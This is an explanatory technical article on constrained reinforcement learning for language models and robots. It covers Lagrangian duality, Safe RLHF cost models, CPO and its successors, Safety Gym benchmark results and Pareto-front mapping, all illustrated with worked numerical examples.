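# Training a policy to raise one reward model while a second reward model sets a safety limit

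## The problem: one score to raise and another to keep within a limit

Reinforcement learning methods score a system's actions with a reward function and adjust the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second score, called a cost, and sets a limit on it. Training then raises the reward as high as possible while keeping the cost within the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) lists applications ranging from highway management in 1982 to power grids, finance and robotics.

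Since 2023, researchers have also trained language models this way. The reward represents how helpful a reply is, and the cost represents how harmful it is. Being helpful and avoiding harm conflict on some requests, since a model that refuses everything avoids harm but is useless. Neither helpfulness nor harm can be measured directly, so developers estimate both with neural networks that learn from human or AI judgements.

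### Policies and reward models

Training changes the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a robot, the situation might be the position of its joints and the action a set of motor commands. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), as Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Treating a whole reply as one action is often simpler, and π(y|x) is then the probability that policy π gives reply y to prompt x.

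A reward model scores replies. People find it hard to give a reply a consistent mark but fairly easy to say which of two replies is better, so developers collect comparisons and fit scores to them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

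P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to 88%. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons, which pushes the preferred reply's score above the other's.

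This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences. The shift doesn't change which reply has the highest reward, but it can change which replies fall within a cost limit, so a cost needs a fixed zero. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) also asked annotators whether each reply was safe or harmful, and added terms to the loss that push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. The result is a cost model, a second reward model that scores harm, with zero as the boundary between safe and harmful.

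Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives: measurable scores that training raises in place of a goal that nobody can compute. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise argue that it is often better to think of a reward function as a proxy for the true objective than as its definition. Training that pushes a proxy too far can make the true goal worse, and the usual precaution is to keep the policy close to a reference model, π_ref, normally the model from which training started. The objective becomes

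J_R(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where J_R is the expected reward and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over replies drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows quickly when the policy favours replies that the reference model would hardly ever give. A larger β holds the policy closer. The best policy for this objective has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A reply that scores β points more than another has its odds against that other reply multiplied by e, about 2.7.

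### The constrained problem

Let J_C(π) be the expected cost of a policy, and d the limit. The constrained problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

When actions come in sequence, the problem is called a constrained Markov decision process, and J_R and J_C are expected totals over all steps, discounted by a factor γ per step. Many papers replace the cost with a second reward that must stay above a threshold. Dai and colleagues add their d to the expected cost and require the sum to be at most zero, so their d is the negative of the d here.

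The limit applies to an average. Dai and colleagues first formulated a stricter requirement, that every reply to every prompt be within the limit, but dropped it because reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee it. A policy that meets the limit on average may still produce some replies well above d.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible replies and the limit is an expected cost of 3. Reply A is a refusal, with cost 0 and reward 0. Reply B is a careful partial answer, with cost 2 and reward 6. Reply C is a complete and risky answer, with cost 10 and reward 10.

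A policy that always gives B has an expected reward of 6 and an expected cost one unit below the limit. Moving all the probability from B to C would add 4 to the expected reward and 8 to the expected cost, so the policy can move only 1/8 of it before reaching the limit. It then gives B with probability 7/8 and C with probability 1/8, for an expected cost of 1.75 + 1.25 = 3 and an expected reward of 5.25 + 1.25 = 6.5. Every other policy within the limit has a lower expected reward. For example, a mixture of A and C with the same expected cost has an expected reward of only 3.

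So the best policy randomises, which is never necessary when there is only a reward to maximise. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which ruling out randomisation can reduce the reward by as much as the difference between the best policy and the worst. It also proves that deciding whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The post acknowledges that engineers may still have reasons to avoid randomisation, since a system that behaves differently in identical situations is hard to explain and hold to account.

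### Why the exact problem is a linear programme

With one reply per prompt, expected reward and expected cost are averages of the replies' scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Sequences of actions are more complicated because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. Suppose a robot must turn right twice to reach a goal, and turns right with probability p each time. It reaches the goal with probability p², so it never arrives at p = 0 and always arrives at p = 1, but at p = 0.5 it arrives a quarter of the time rather than half.

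The way round this is to describe a policy by what it ends up doing. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t).

Expected reward is then the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, and expected cost is the sum of ρ(s, a) · c(s, a). Both are linear in ρ. The average of two policies' occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of a policy. For example, averaging those of the robot that never turns right and the robot that always does gives the occupancy measure of a policy that turns right half the time at the first junction and always at the second. That policy arrives half the time. In general, dividing ρ(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s recovers the policy, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows.

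Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The discounted number of visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from elsewhere. That gives one linear equation per state. The whole problem is therefore

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, the flow equation for every state, and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

This is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear quantity over a region with flat sides. Karwowski and colleagues describe the region without a cost limit as a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners all correspond to policies that never randomise. In the three-reply example it is a triangle with corners A, B and C. The cost limit cuts across the triangle and creates a new corner on the edge between B and C, one eighth of the way along, where the best policy lies.

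Standard software can solve linear programmes of moderate size, but the programme for a language model is too large to write down. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of just 20 tokens. The linear form is useful mainly for proving results about methods that do scale.

### The multiplier as a price

Those methods turn the limit into a charge. The Lagrangian of the problem is

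L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of c, the score that must stay within the limit. A policy that exceeds the limit receives a penalty for the excess, and one that stays below it receives a bonus. When λ is fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the single score r − λc, and any standard algorithm applies.

The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of L that any policy can reach for a given λ. A policy within the limit has no positive net penalty, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best reward obtainable within the limit, and the dual problem is to find the λ that makes this bound lowest. This is easy because D is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and λ is a single number. The usual rule raises λ in proportion to the excess when the cost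 is above d, and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is below d. Primal-dual training alternates this step with policy updates.

The duality gap is the distance between the lowest upper bound given by the Lagrangian and the best achievable reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). To outline the proof, let V(d) be the best reward obtainable under limit d. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, some policy has exactly that average, because the set of occupancy measures is convex. Its reward and cost are the averages of the two original policies' rewards and costs. V at the midpoint is therefore at least the average of V at the two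 ends, so V is concave. At every interior point, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it and never falls below it, and the slope of that line is the Lagrange multiplier that closes the gap.

In the example, V rises by 3 per unit of limit up to d = 2, by 0.5 per unit from there to d = 10, and is flat afterwards. At d = 3 the slope is 0.5, so the right Lagrange multiplier is 0.5, which is also the extra reward from permitting one more unit of cost. The result depends on randomisation. If the policy had to choose a single reply, its best choice within the limit would be B, with a reward of 6, but no multiplier would bring the upper bound below 6.5.

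At the optimum, λ · (J_C − d) = 0. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that λ is zero when J_C is below the limit d, and can be positive only when J_C equals d. With a limit of 12, the policy would give C every time, and the limit would have no effect on training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) restates a known upper bound on λ. For any policy with J_C below d, λ is at most the difference between the optimal reward and that policy's reward, divided by d − J_C. Always giving B keeps J_C one unit below the limit and earns 0.5 less reward than the optimum, so λ is at most 0.5, which is its exact value in this example.

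The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore multiplies the error by 100. They acknowledge that many networks in use output only the mean, and perhaps the variance, of a distribution, so they cannot closely imitate every policy. They also tested the theory on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved for the best policy exactly at each weight on the safety constraint, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero.

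The result also assumes that each action has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and the policy must perform well under the worst value in that range. The gap is positive in this case but zero if the range narrows to a single value.

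### What a price cannot select

Finding the right penalty weight λ does not solve the problem. The table gives the penalised score of each reply in the example at several values of λ, together with the ceiling D(λ).

| Price λ | A | B: 6 − 2λ | C: 10 − 10λ | Best reply | Ceiling D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | C | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 5.2 | 6 | C | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | B, C or any mixture | 6.5 |
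| 0.6 | 0 | 4.8 | 4 | B | 6.6 |
| 3.5 | 0 | −1 | −25 | A | 10.5 |

When the penalty weight is below 0.5, the optimiser always picks C, whose safety score is more than three times the limit. Just above 0.5, it always picks B, which stays further below the limit than necessary. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of B and C has the same penalised score, including the mixtures that break the limit. The right policy is one of these mixtures, but maximising the penalised score doesn't single it out.

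Calvo-Fullana and colleagues made this point with a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. Their constraints set minimum amounts, so the weights act as bonuses. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can. If either is above 1, it stays in one region permanently. If both equal 1, all policies score the same. They conclude that no fixed weighting of the rewards singles out the policy that solves the problem, and that primal-dual training does not in general converge to it either.

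Such training does get the average over time right. In the three-reply example, each round with C raises the multiplier by 7 steps (a score of 10 against a limit of 3) and each round with B lowers it by 1. The multiplier can hover around 0.5 only if C comes up once for every seven Bs, which gives C the correct share of 1/8. But the policy at any given moment is all B or all C, so keeping the last policy gives the wrong answer. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose feeding the current multiplier to the policy as an extra input and continuing to update the multiplier after training ends. One can also average the policies from the whole run, though averaging the weights of neural networks is not the same thing. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' primal-dual run, the multiplier crossed the critical value about 8,000 episodes before the policy changed, and the violation grew in the meantime.

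The KL penalty removes the tie. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that the penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so there is exactly one best policy. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and β = 1. The best policy for a given multiplier λ then gives each reply a probability proportional to exp(r − λc), which changes smoothly with λ. Setting λ to about 0.74 brings the expected cost to 3, with C at 12.7%, B at 86.3% and A at 0.9%. The expected reward is then about 6.45, which is 0.05 lower than without the penalty. With β = 0.1, the required λ falls to about 0.52 and the switch from C to B becomes much more abrupt, so a weak penalty leaves much of the practical difficulty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds that the exact formula holds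 only if the policy can take any form. When the policy is a neural network, the objective is no longer concave in the network's weights, and practical algorithms go back to alternating updates.

### Pareto-optimal policies

A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy has a higher expected reward at the same or lower cost, or a lower cost at the same or higher expected reward. In the example, every mixture of A and B and every mixture of B and C is Pareto-optimal, but mixtures of A and C are not. A Pareto-optimal policy can still break the limit, as the policy of always giving C does.

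A solution of the constrained problem nearly always has this property. No policy can earn more reward at the same or lower cost, because that policy would also be within the limit and would have been the solution instead. The property fails only if another policy earns the same reward at a lower cost. This can't happen if the solution is unique, or if the price is positive, since the lower-cost policy would then have a higher penalised score. It can happen when the limit has no effect. For example, if we add a fourth reply with cost 11 and reward 10 and set the limit at 12, an optimiser that maximises only reward could return either C or the new reply. Choosing the lowest-cost policy among those tied on reward fixes this. These results apply to the true optimum over all policies, so the policy from a training run that gets stuck earlier may lack the property.

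Paternain and colleagues note that varying the limit gives the same set of Pareto-optimal trade-offs as varying the weight on the safety score. In the three-reply example, however, the limit selects a single point on an edge, while the weight selects a corner or, at the critical value, a whole edge.

The costs of 0, 2 and 10 for A, B and C are one network's estimates of harm, and the rewards are another network's estimates, though the discussion so far has treated the costs as the real harms. Either estimate can be wrong, and Liu and colleagues list this double misspecification among the weaknesses of the approach. If the real harm of C were 18, the policy that the cost model scores at exactly 3 would have a real expected cost of 4, and nothing in the training run would show that the policy exceeded the limit.

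## Constrained Policy Optimization: greedy steps inside a safe region

The linear programme for a neural network is too large to write down, so training starts from one policy and improves it in small steps. Each step is greedy, meaning it takes the allowed direction that raises the estimated reward fastest. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called CPO that tries to keep every policy during training within the cost limit, not only the last one. This matters most when training on a physical robot, which can do damage long before training ends.

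### Policy gradients, trust regions and PPO

Let θ stand for the weights of the network. The policy gradient g is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the expected reward fastest. To estimate it, the training program runs the current policy and computes an advantage A(s, a) for each action taken: the expected future reward after action a in state s, minus the policy's average from that state. Up to a constant factor,

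g = average of A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s).

Moving θ along g makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely.

The estimate is reliable only near the current policy, because a different policy would visit different states. Training therefore uses a surrogate, which evaluates the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visited. The surrogate has the right slope at the current policy, but its error can grow as the new policy moves away, and one oversized step can ruin a network. A trust region limits each step by keeping the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one below a small number δ. Unlike the KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, the trust region moves with the policy, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01, which lets at most about 7% of the probability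 shift between actions in one update, averaged over states.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) computes this limited step using the curvature of the KL divergence. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets a similar effect more cheaply. Let w be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" replaces values outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose ε = 0.2 and an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%. Raising it to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further brings no extra gain. PPO has no built-in cost limit, so developers usually add a multiplier, including when they train language models with a learned cost model.

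### One CPO update

CPO adds the cost limit to the trust-region step. Let b be the gradient of the expected cost, and let c = J_C − d be the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if there is room). Achiam and colleagues replace reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. The update Δ to the weights then solves a small problem:

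maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The solution has the form

Δ = (1/μ) · H⁻¹(g − λb),

where λ is the price on cost and μ is a second multiplier, for the trust region. However large the network, only these two numbers remain to be found, and with a single constraint there is a formula for them. Inverting H would be too expensive, so the program approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by an iterative method called conjugate gradients.

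The approximations may be wrong even over a short distance, so CPO uses a line search to shorten the proposed step until the sampled surrogates satisfy the cost limit and the trust region. If no step inside the trust region can bring the policy back within the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step in the direction that reduces cost fastest, regardless of reward.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, a reward gradient of (1, 1) and a cost gradient of (1, 0). Increasing the first parameter raises both reward and cost, while increasing the second raises only reward. Let H be the identity matrix and let the step length be at most 1. The table shows the update for different starting points.

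| Excess over the limit, c | Update | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost | Price λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.71, 0.71) | +1.41 | +0.71 | 0 |
| −0.3 | (0.30, 0.95) | +1.25 | +0.30 | 0.69 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | +1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (−0.50, 0.87) | +0.37 | −0.50 | 1.58 |
| 1.2 | (−1, 0), recovery | −1.00 | −1.00 | none |

When the policy is well within the safety limit, CPO takes the same step as ordinary training. When the policy is already at the limit, that step would exceed it, so CPO takes a different one, and the predicted gain falls from 1.41 to 1. Here λ is 1, which exactly cancels the part of the reward gradient that would raise the cost. CPO computes λ from scratch at every update, whereas primal-dual training adjusts it gradually from one round to the next.

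### What the violation bound allows

Achiam and colleagues first derived a stricter update, which adds a safety margin to the predicted cost that grows with the KL divergence. Given exact averages and a safe starting policy, it would keep every policy within the limit. But the margin is so steep when the discount factor γ is close to 1 that the steps might be tiny. CPO drops the margin and accepts a possible violation, bounded by

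J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)².

ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage in a state, where the advantages come from the old policy and the average is over the new policy's actions.

In the experiments, δ was 0.01 and γ was 0.995, which makes the second term about 5,600 times ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 200. With a limit of 10, the bound is above 200 whenever ε_C exceeds about 0.034, so it excludes no possible total. The bound also assumes an exact solution to the surrogate problem, with true averages over states and actions. The actual algorithm uses sampled averages and a linearised problem, so the bound suggests that violations will be small but does not guarantee it.

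### Tests against simple multipliers

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots. In one task, a robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe strip. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in all the experiments. A primal-dual baseline with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. With a four-legged robot, the baseline roughly satisfied the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the baseline's multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but could sharply reduce the reward.

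Fixed penalties did worse. For the four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced a policy that never learned to earn any reward. This is the same kind of jump as the one from reply C to reply B in the three-reply example.

A larger comparison gave a different result. OpenAI's release note *Safety Gym* (November 2019) introduced a suite of simulated robot tasks for measuring constrained reinforcement learning. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran five algorithms on the suite's 18 constrained environments, in which three kinds of robot reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. They ran each algorithm three times per environment, with a limit of 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. The table gives averages relative to PPO without a limit. "Violation" is the cost above 25, as a share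 of PPO's excess.

| Method | Reward | Violation at the end | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO removed only about two-fifths of the excess cost, while the multiplier methods removed nearly all of it. CPO earned much more reward, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that stays within it. They include Achiam, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, and they acknowledge that their finding contradicts its result. They attribute the discrepancy to CPO's approximation errors in harder environments.

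The comparison is limited because Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand, and they caution that better settings may exist. They also left out a network that Achiam and colleagues used in 2017 to predict whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, adding its output to the cost as a safety margin. That margin almost completely offset CPO's remaining errors in the 2017 experiments, though CPO came close to meeting the limit without it. The multiplier methods had their own serious weakness on the four-legged robot, where PPO with a multiplier earned practically no reward and TRPO with a multiplier earned about 5% of what unconstrained PPO did.

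### Damping the multiplier

Policies trained with simple multipliers met the limit at the end of training but often exceeded it along the way. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillating or overshooting costs in most Safety Gym environments. The usual rule for λ is a form of integral control, which responds to the accumulated excess over the limit. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks only when the cost has come back down to it. The penalty is therefore strongest just when the policy no longer needs correcting, so the cost falls too far. λ then slowly decreases and the cycle repeats, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

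Stooke and colleagues add two terms, which turns the rule into a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d (no longer the weight update), and I is the running sum of past excesses, which never goes below zero. The symbol ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K set the strength of each term. Suppose the running sum is 100 and the cost then drops to 5 below the limit, which lowers the sum to 95. With K_I = 0.01, the integral term alone gives a multiplier of 0.95. A proportional term with K_P = 0.1 subtracts 0.5 and immediately lowers the multiplier to 0.45. The derivative term acts earlier, by raising the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

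In tests by Stooke and colleagues, the proportional term damped most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings. A very large K_I also stopped the oscillation, but it made λ swing between extremes and reduced the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the correct λ by 10, so settings tuned for one task may fail on another. To address this, they rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, which made learning curves nearly identical when they scaled rewards up or down by a factor of 10.

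Later tests have been less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO with an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a wheeled-robot task, the two methods had the same score, and PID control had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). So the benefit of damping seems to depend on the task and on how badly the undamped multiplier was tuned.

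### Projection, first-order solutions and switching

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), or PCPO, also applies the cost limit at every step, but it first takes the best reward step and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the limit. It measures distance either by KL divergence or in the network's weights. In the two-parameter example with no room left, the reward step is (0.71, 0.71) and the nearest allowed point is (0, 0.71). The predicted gain is 0.71, compared with 1 for CPO, because projection shortens the step.

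Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trace CPO's errors to three sources: sampling, the straight-line and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inversion of H. Their method, FOCOPS, avoids the last two by first ignoring the network and asking which policy of any form would be the best update. The answer is

π(a|s) proportional to π_old(a|s) · exp((A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) / τ),

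where A_C is the advantage for cost and τ controls how far the policy moves. This resembles the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the old policy in place of the reference model. FOCOPS then trains the network towards this target using gradients alone. In practice, Zhang and colleagues fix τ in advance and adjust λ with the ordinary multiplier rule, so part of the tuning problem returns.

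*CRPO* (Xu, Lang and Lan, 2020) uses no multipliers. If the estimated cost is at most d + η, where η is a small tolerance, it takes an ordinary reward step. Otherwise it takes a step that only reduces cost. In the two-parameter example, a policy at the limit would take the forbidden step (0.71, 0.71) and then, if the cost exceeded d + η, the step (−1, 0). Together these steps raise the reward by 0.41, whereas two CPO steps would raise it by 2 if the gradients stayed the same. But CRPO has no delay while a multiplier comes back down, and it works with any standard optimiser.

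CRPO also has stronger theoretical guarantees. Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates both the shortfall in reward and the violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so halving them takes four times as many updates. In the best earlier result they cite for a primal-dual method with function approximation, the violation shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many. The proof for CRPO covers a policy drawn at random from those that met the limit to within the tolerance, not the final policy, which developers normally keep.

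Switching wastes steps when the gradients conflict. Gu, Shi and colleagues, in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, found that CRPO used only 35.6% of its steps to raise reward. Their method, ESPO, treats a band around the limit separately. Inside the band, if the direction that raises reward and the direction that lowers cost are more than 90° apart, ESPO removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines the results. In the two-parameter example, mixing the results equally gives (−0.25, 0.75), which both raises reward and lowers cost. ESPO used 99.4% of its steps at least partly to raise reward.

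### Why greedy steps stall

CPO stops when g = λb, meaning every small change that would raise the reward would also push the cost over the limit. If the cost gradient and the reward gradient in the example were both (1, 0), CPO could not improve a policy at the limit. In the linear programme over occupancy measures, such a point is the best policy overall. For a neural network, it may be only a local optimum, because neither the reward nor the cost is linear in the weights.

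In the earlier example, a robot earns a reward of 1 if it turns right twice, and it turns right each time with probability p. Suppose now that one right turn and one left turn, in either order, lead to a hazard with cost 1, and that the limit on expected cost is 0.2. The expected reward is p² and the expected cost is 2p(1 − p), so the limit allows only values of p below 0.113 or above 0.887. Starting from p = 0.05, small safe steps raise p to 0.113 and stop there, with an expected reward of 0.013. A robot that always turned right would earn 1 at no cost, but every gradual path to that policy passes through p = 0.5, where the expected cost is 0.5.

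CRPO would get stuck at about the same place, since it steps back as soon as the cost exceeds the tolerance. A multiplier that started at zero and rose slowly could let the robot cross the gap, but the robot would break the limit during training. If the robot could remember its first turn, there would be no gap. It could learn to repeat that turn, which brings the cost to zero, and then gradually make the first turn a right one. This reflects the convexity of the set of occupancy measures, since a straight line between the occupancy measures of two policies within the limit never leaves it. The same convexity makes it possible to analyse ascent along the edges of the policy polytope.

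Sampling adds another obstacle because the gradients come from the current policy's behavior. If the policy almost never reaches the goal, the gradients contain little information about the reward there.

### Newer methods for leaving the boundary

Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) studied tasks in which the only acceptable cost is zero in *SB-TRPO*. They argue that CPO's recovery steps first drive the policy to safe but useless behaviour, such as barely moving. Any improvement from there would temporarily raise the cost, which CPO does not allow. In their measurements, CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it. Multipliers have a related problem because the cost can never be below a limit of zero, so the multiplier never comes down.

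SB-TRPO has no separate recovery phase. At each update, it computes the best reward step and the best cost-reducing step within the trust region, then mixes them, giving the reward step as much weight as it can while still achieving a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction (75% in the main experiments). In the two-parameter example, the mixture is (−0.75, 0.10), which lowers the cost by 0.75 and the reward by 0.65. A pure recovery step would lower the reward by 1. The best step with the same cost reduction as the mixture would be (−0.75, 0.66), which lowers the reward by only 0.09, but Kanwar and colleagues avoid computing it exactly because the calculation is numerically fragile. Their guarantee that the reward does not fall doesn't cover this example, because it applies only when the cost-reducing step does not oppose the reward gradient.

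They compared the method with 11 others on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five runs each. These results are for a simple robot that must reach a series of goals. "Safe reward" counts the reward of any episode with a violation as zero.

| Method | Safe reward | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 68% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 1.3 | 47% |
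| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.09 | 79% |
| PPO with PID control | −1.8 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.3 | 86% |
| PCPO | −1.3 | 81% |
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 34% |

SB-TRPO gave the best balance on this task, but nearly a third of its episodes still contained a violation, as did more than half on a button-pressing task. CPO was just as good on a task where a hopping robot had to obey a speed limit. Unlike the other methods, SB-TRPO estimates advantages without a learned value network. Adding one raised both its reward and its cost, so leaving it out probably accounts for some of SB-TRPO's safety. SB-TRPO does not apply directly to limits above zero.

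*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FCPO, a method whose updates always have a solution for positive limits, even when the starting policy is unsafe. FCPO replaces the strict limit with a penalty of σ per unit of cost above the limit, and gives no bonus for staying below it. If σ is at least as large as the correct multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. In the two-parameter example at the limit, any σ above 1 gives CPO's step of (0, 1), while σ = 0.5 gives a step that breaks the limit. For the policy that is 1.2 over the limit, σ = 5 gives a step of (−0.97, 0.24), which cuts the cost almost as much as a recovery step but still moves the second parameter in the useful direction.

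The practical version of FCPO alternates between updating the policy (with PPO-style clipping), the allowance for excess cost, and a multiplier. It met a cost limit of 25 in six of eight tasks. The exceptions were the two goal-reaching tasks, where its average costs were about 30 and 31, slightly higher than CPO's. On a swimming robot, FCPO scored 147 at an average cost of 19, while CPO scored 39 at a cost of 27. Sun and colleagues also found that PID control oscillated in the more complex tasks.

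Sun and colleagues trained these policies with one random seed and tested them with ten, so the scores do not show how much results vary between training runs. They also removed the randomness from the policies' actions during testing. On one task this roughly doubled the reward, from about 47 during training to 96, so the tested policy behaved quite differently from the one held to the limit during training.

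## Mapping the Pareto front by solving many constrained problems

Training with a fixed limit d produces one policy, which doesn't show how the reward would change if the limit were slightly looser or tighter. To find out, developers can train again under other limits and plot each policy's expected reward against its expected cost. The Pareto-optimal policies, those that no other policy beats on one score without doing worse on the other, make up the Pareto front of this plot.

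### The epsilon-constraint method

The epsilon-constraint method fixes a limit on one objective, maximises the other, moves the limit and repeats. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits it to Haimes and colleagues in 1971. The method is named after ε, its symbol for the limit, which this report calls d.

Each solution is Pareto-optimal unless another policy earns the same reward at lower cost. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization via Adaptive ε-Constraints Decomposition* (2026) describes a small extra term in the main objective that breaks such ties. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) also gives the converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy solves the constrained problem when the limit is set to its own cost. If another policy earned more reward within that limit, the original policy would not be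 Pareto-optimal.

Suppose we add a reply D, with cost 6 and reward 7, to the earlier replies A (cost 0, reward 0), B (cost 2, reward 6) and C (cost 10, reward 10). The table shows what the method finds as the limit changes.

| Limit d | Best single reply | Reward | Best randomised policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2 | B | 6 | B | 6 |
| 4 | B | 6 | 3/4 B, 1/4 C | 7 |
| 6 | D | 7 | 1/2 B, 1/2 C | 8 |
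| 8 | D | 7 | 1/4 B, 3/4 C | 9 |
| 10 | C | 10 | C | 10 |

Among policies that always give one reply, D is Pareto-optimal and is the best choice at a limit of 6, but no weighted sum of reward and cost selects it. With a weight of λ on cost, D scores 7 − 6λ, which beats B only when λ is below 0.25 and beats C only when λ is above 0.75. In the plot, D lies below the straight line from B to C, and weighted sums never select a point below a line joining two other available points.

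The front has no such dents if policies may randomise, because mixing B and C equally gives a reward of 8 at the same cost as D. So this weakness of weighted sums matters only when developers rule out randomisation. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of medical treatment protocols, which should not depend on chance.

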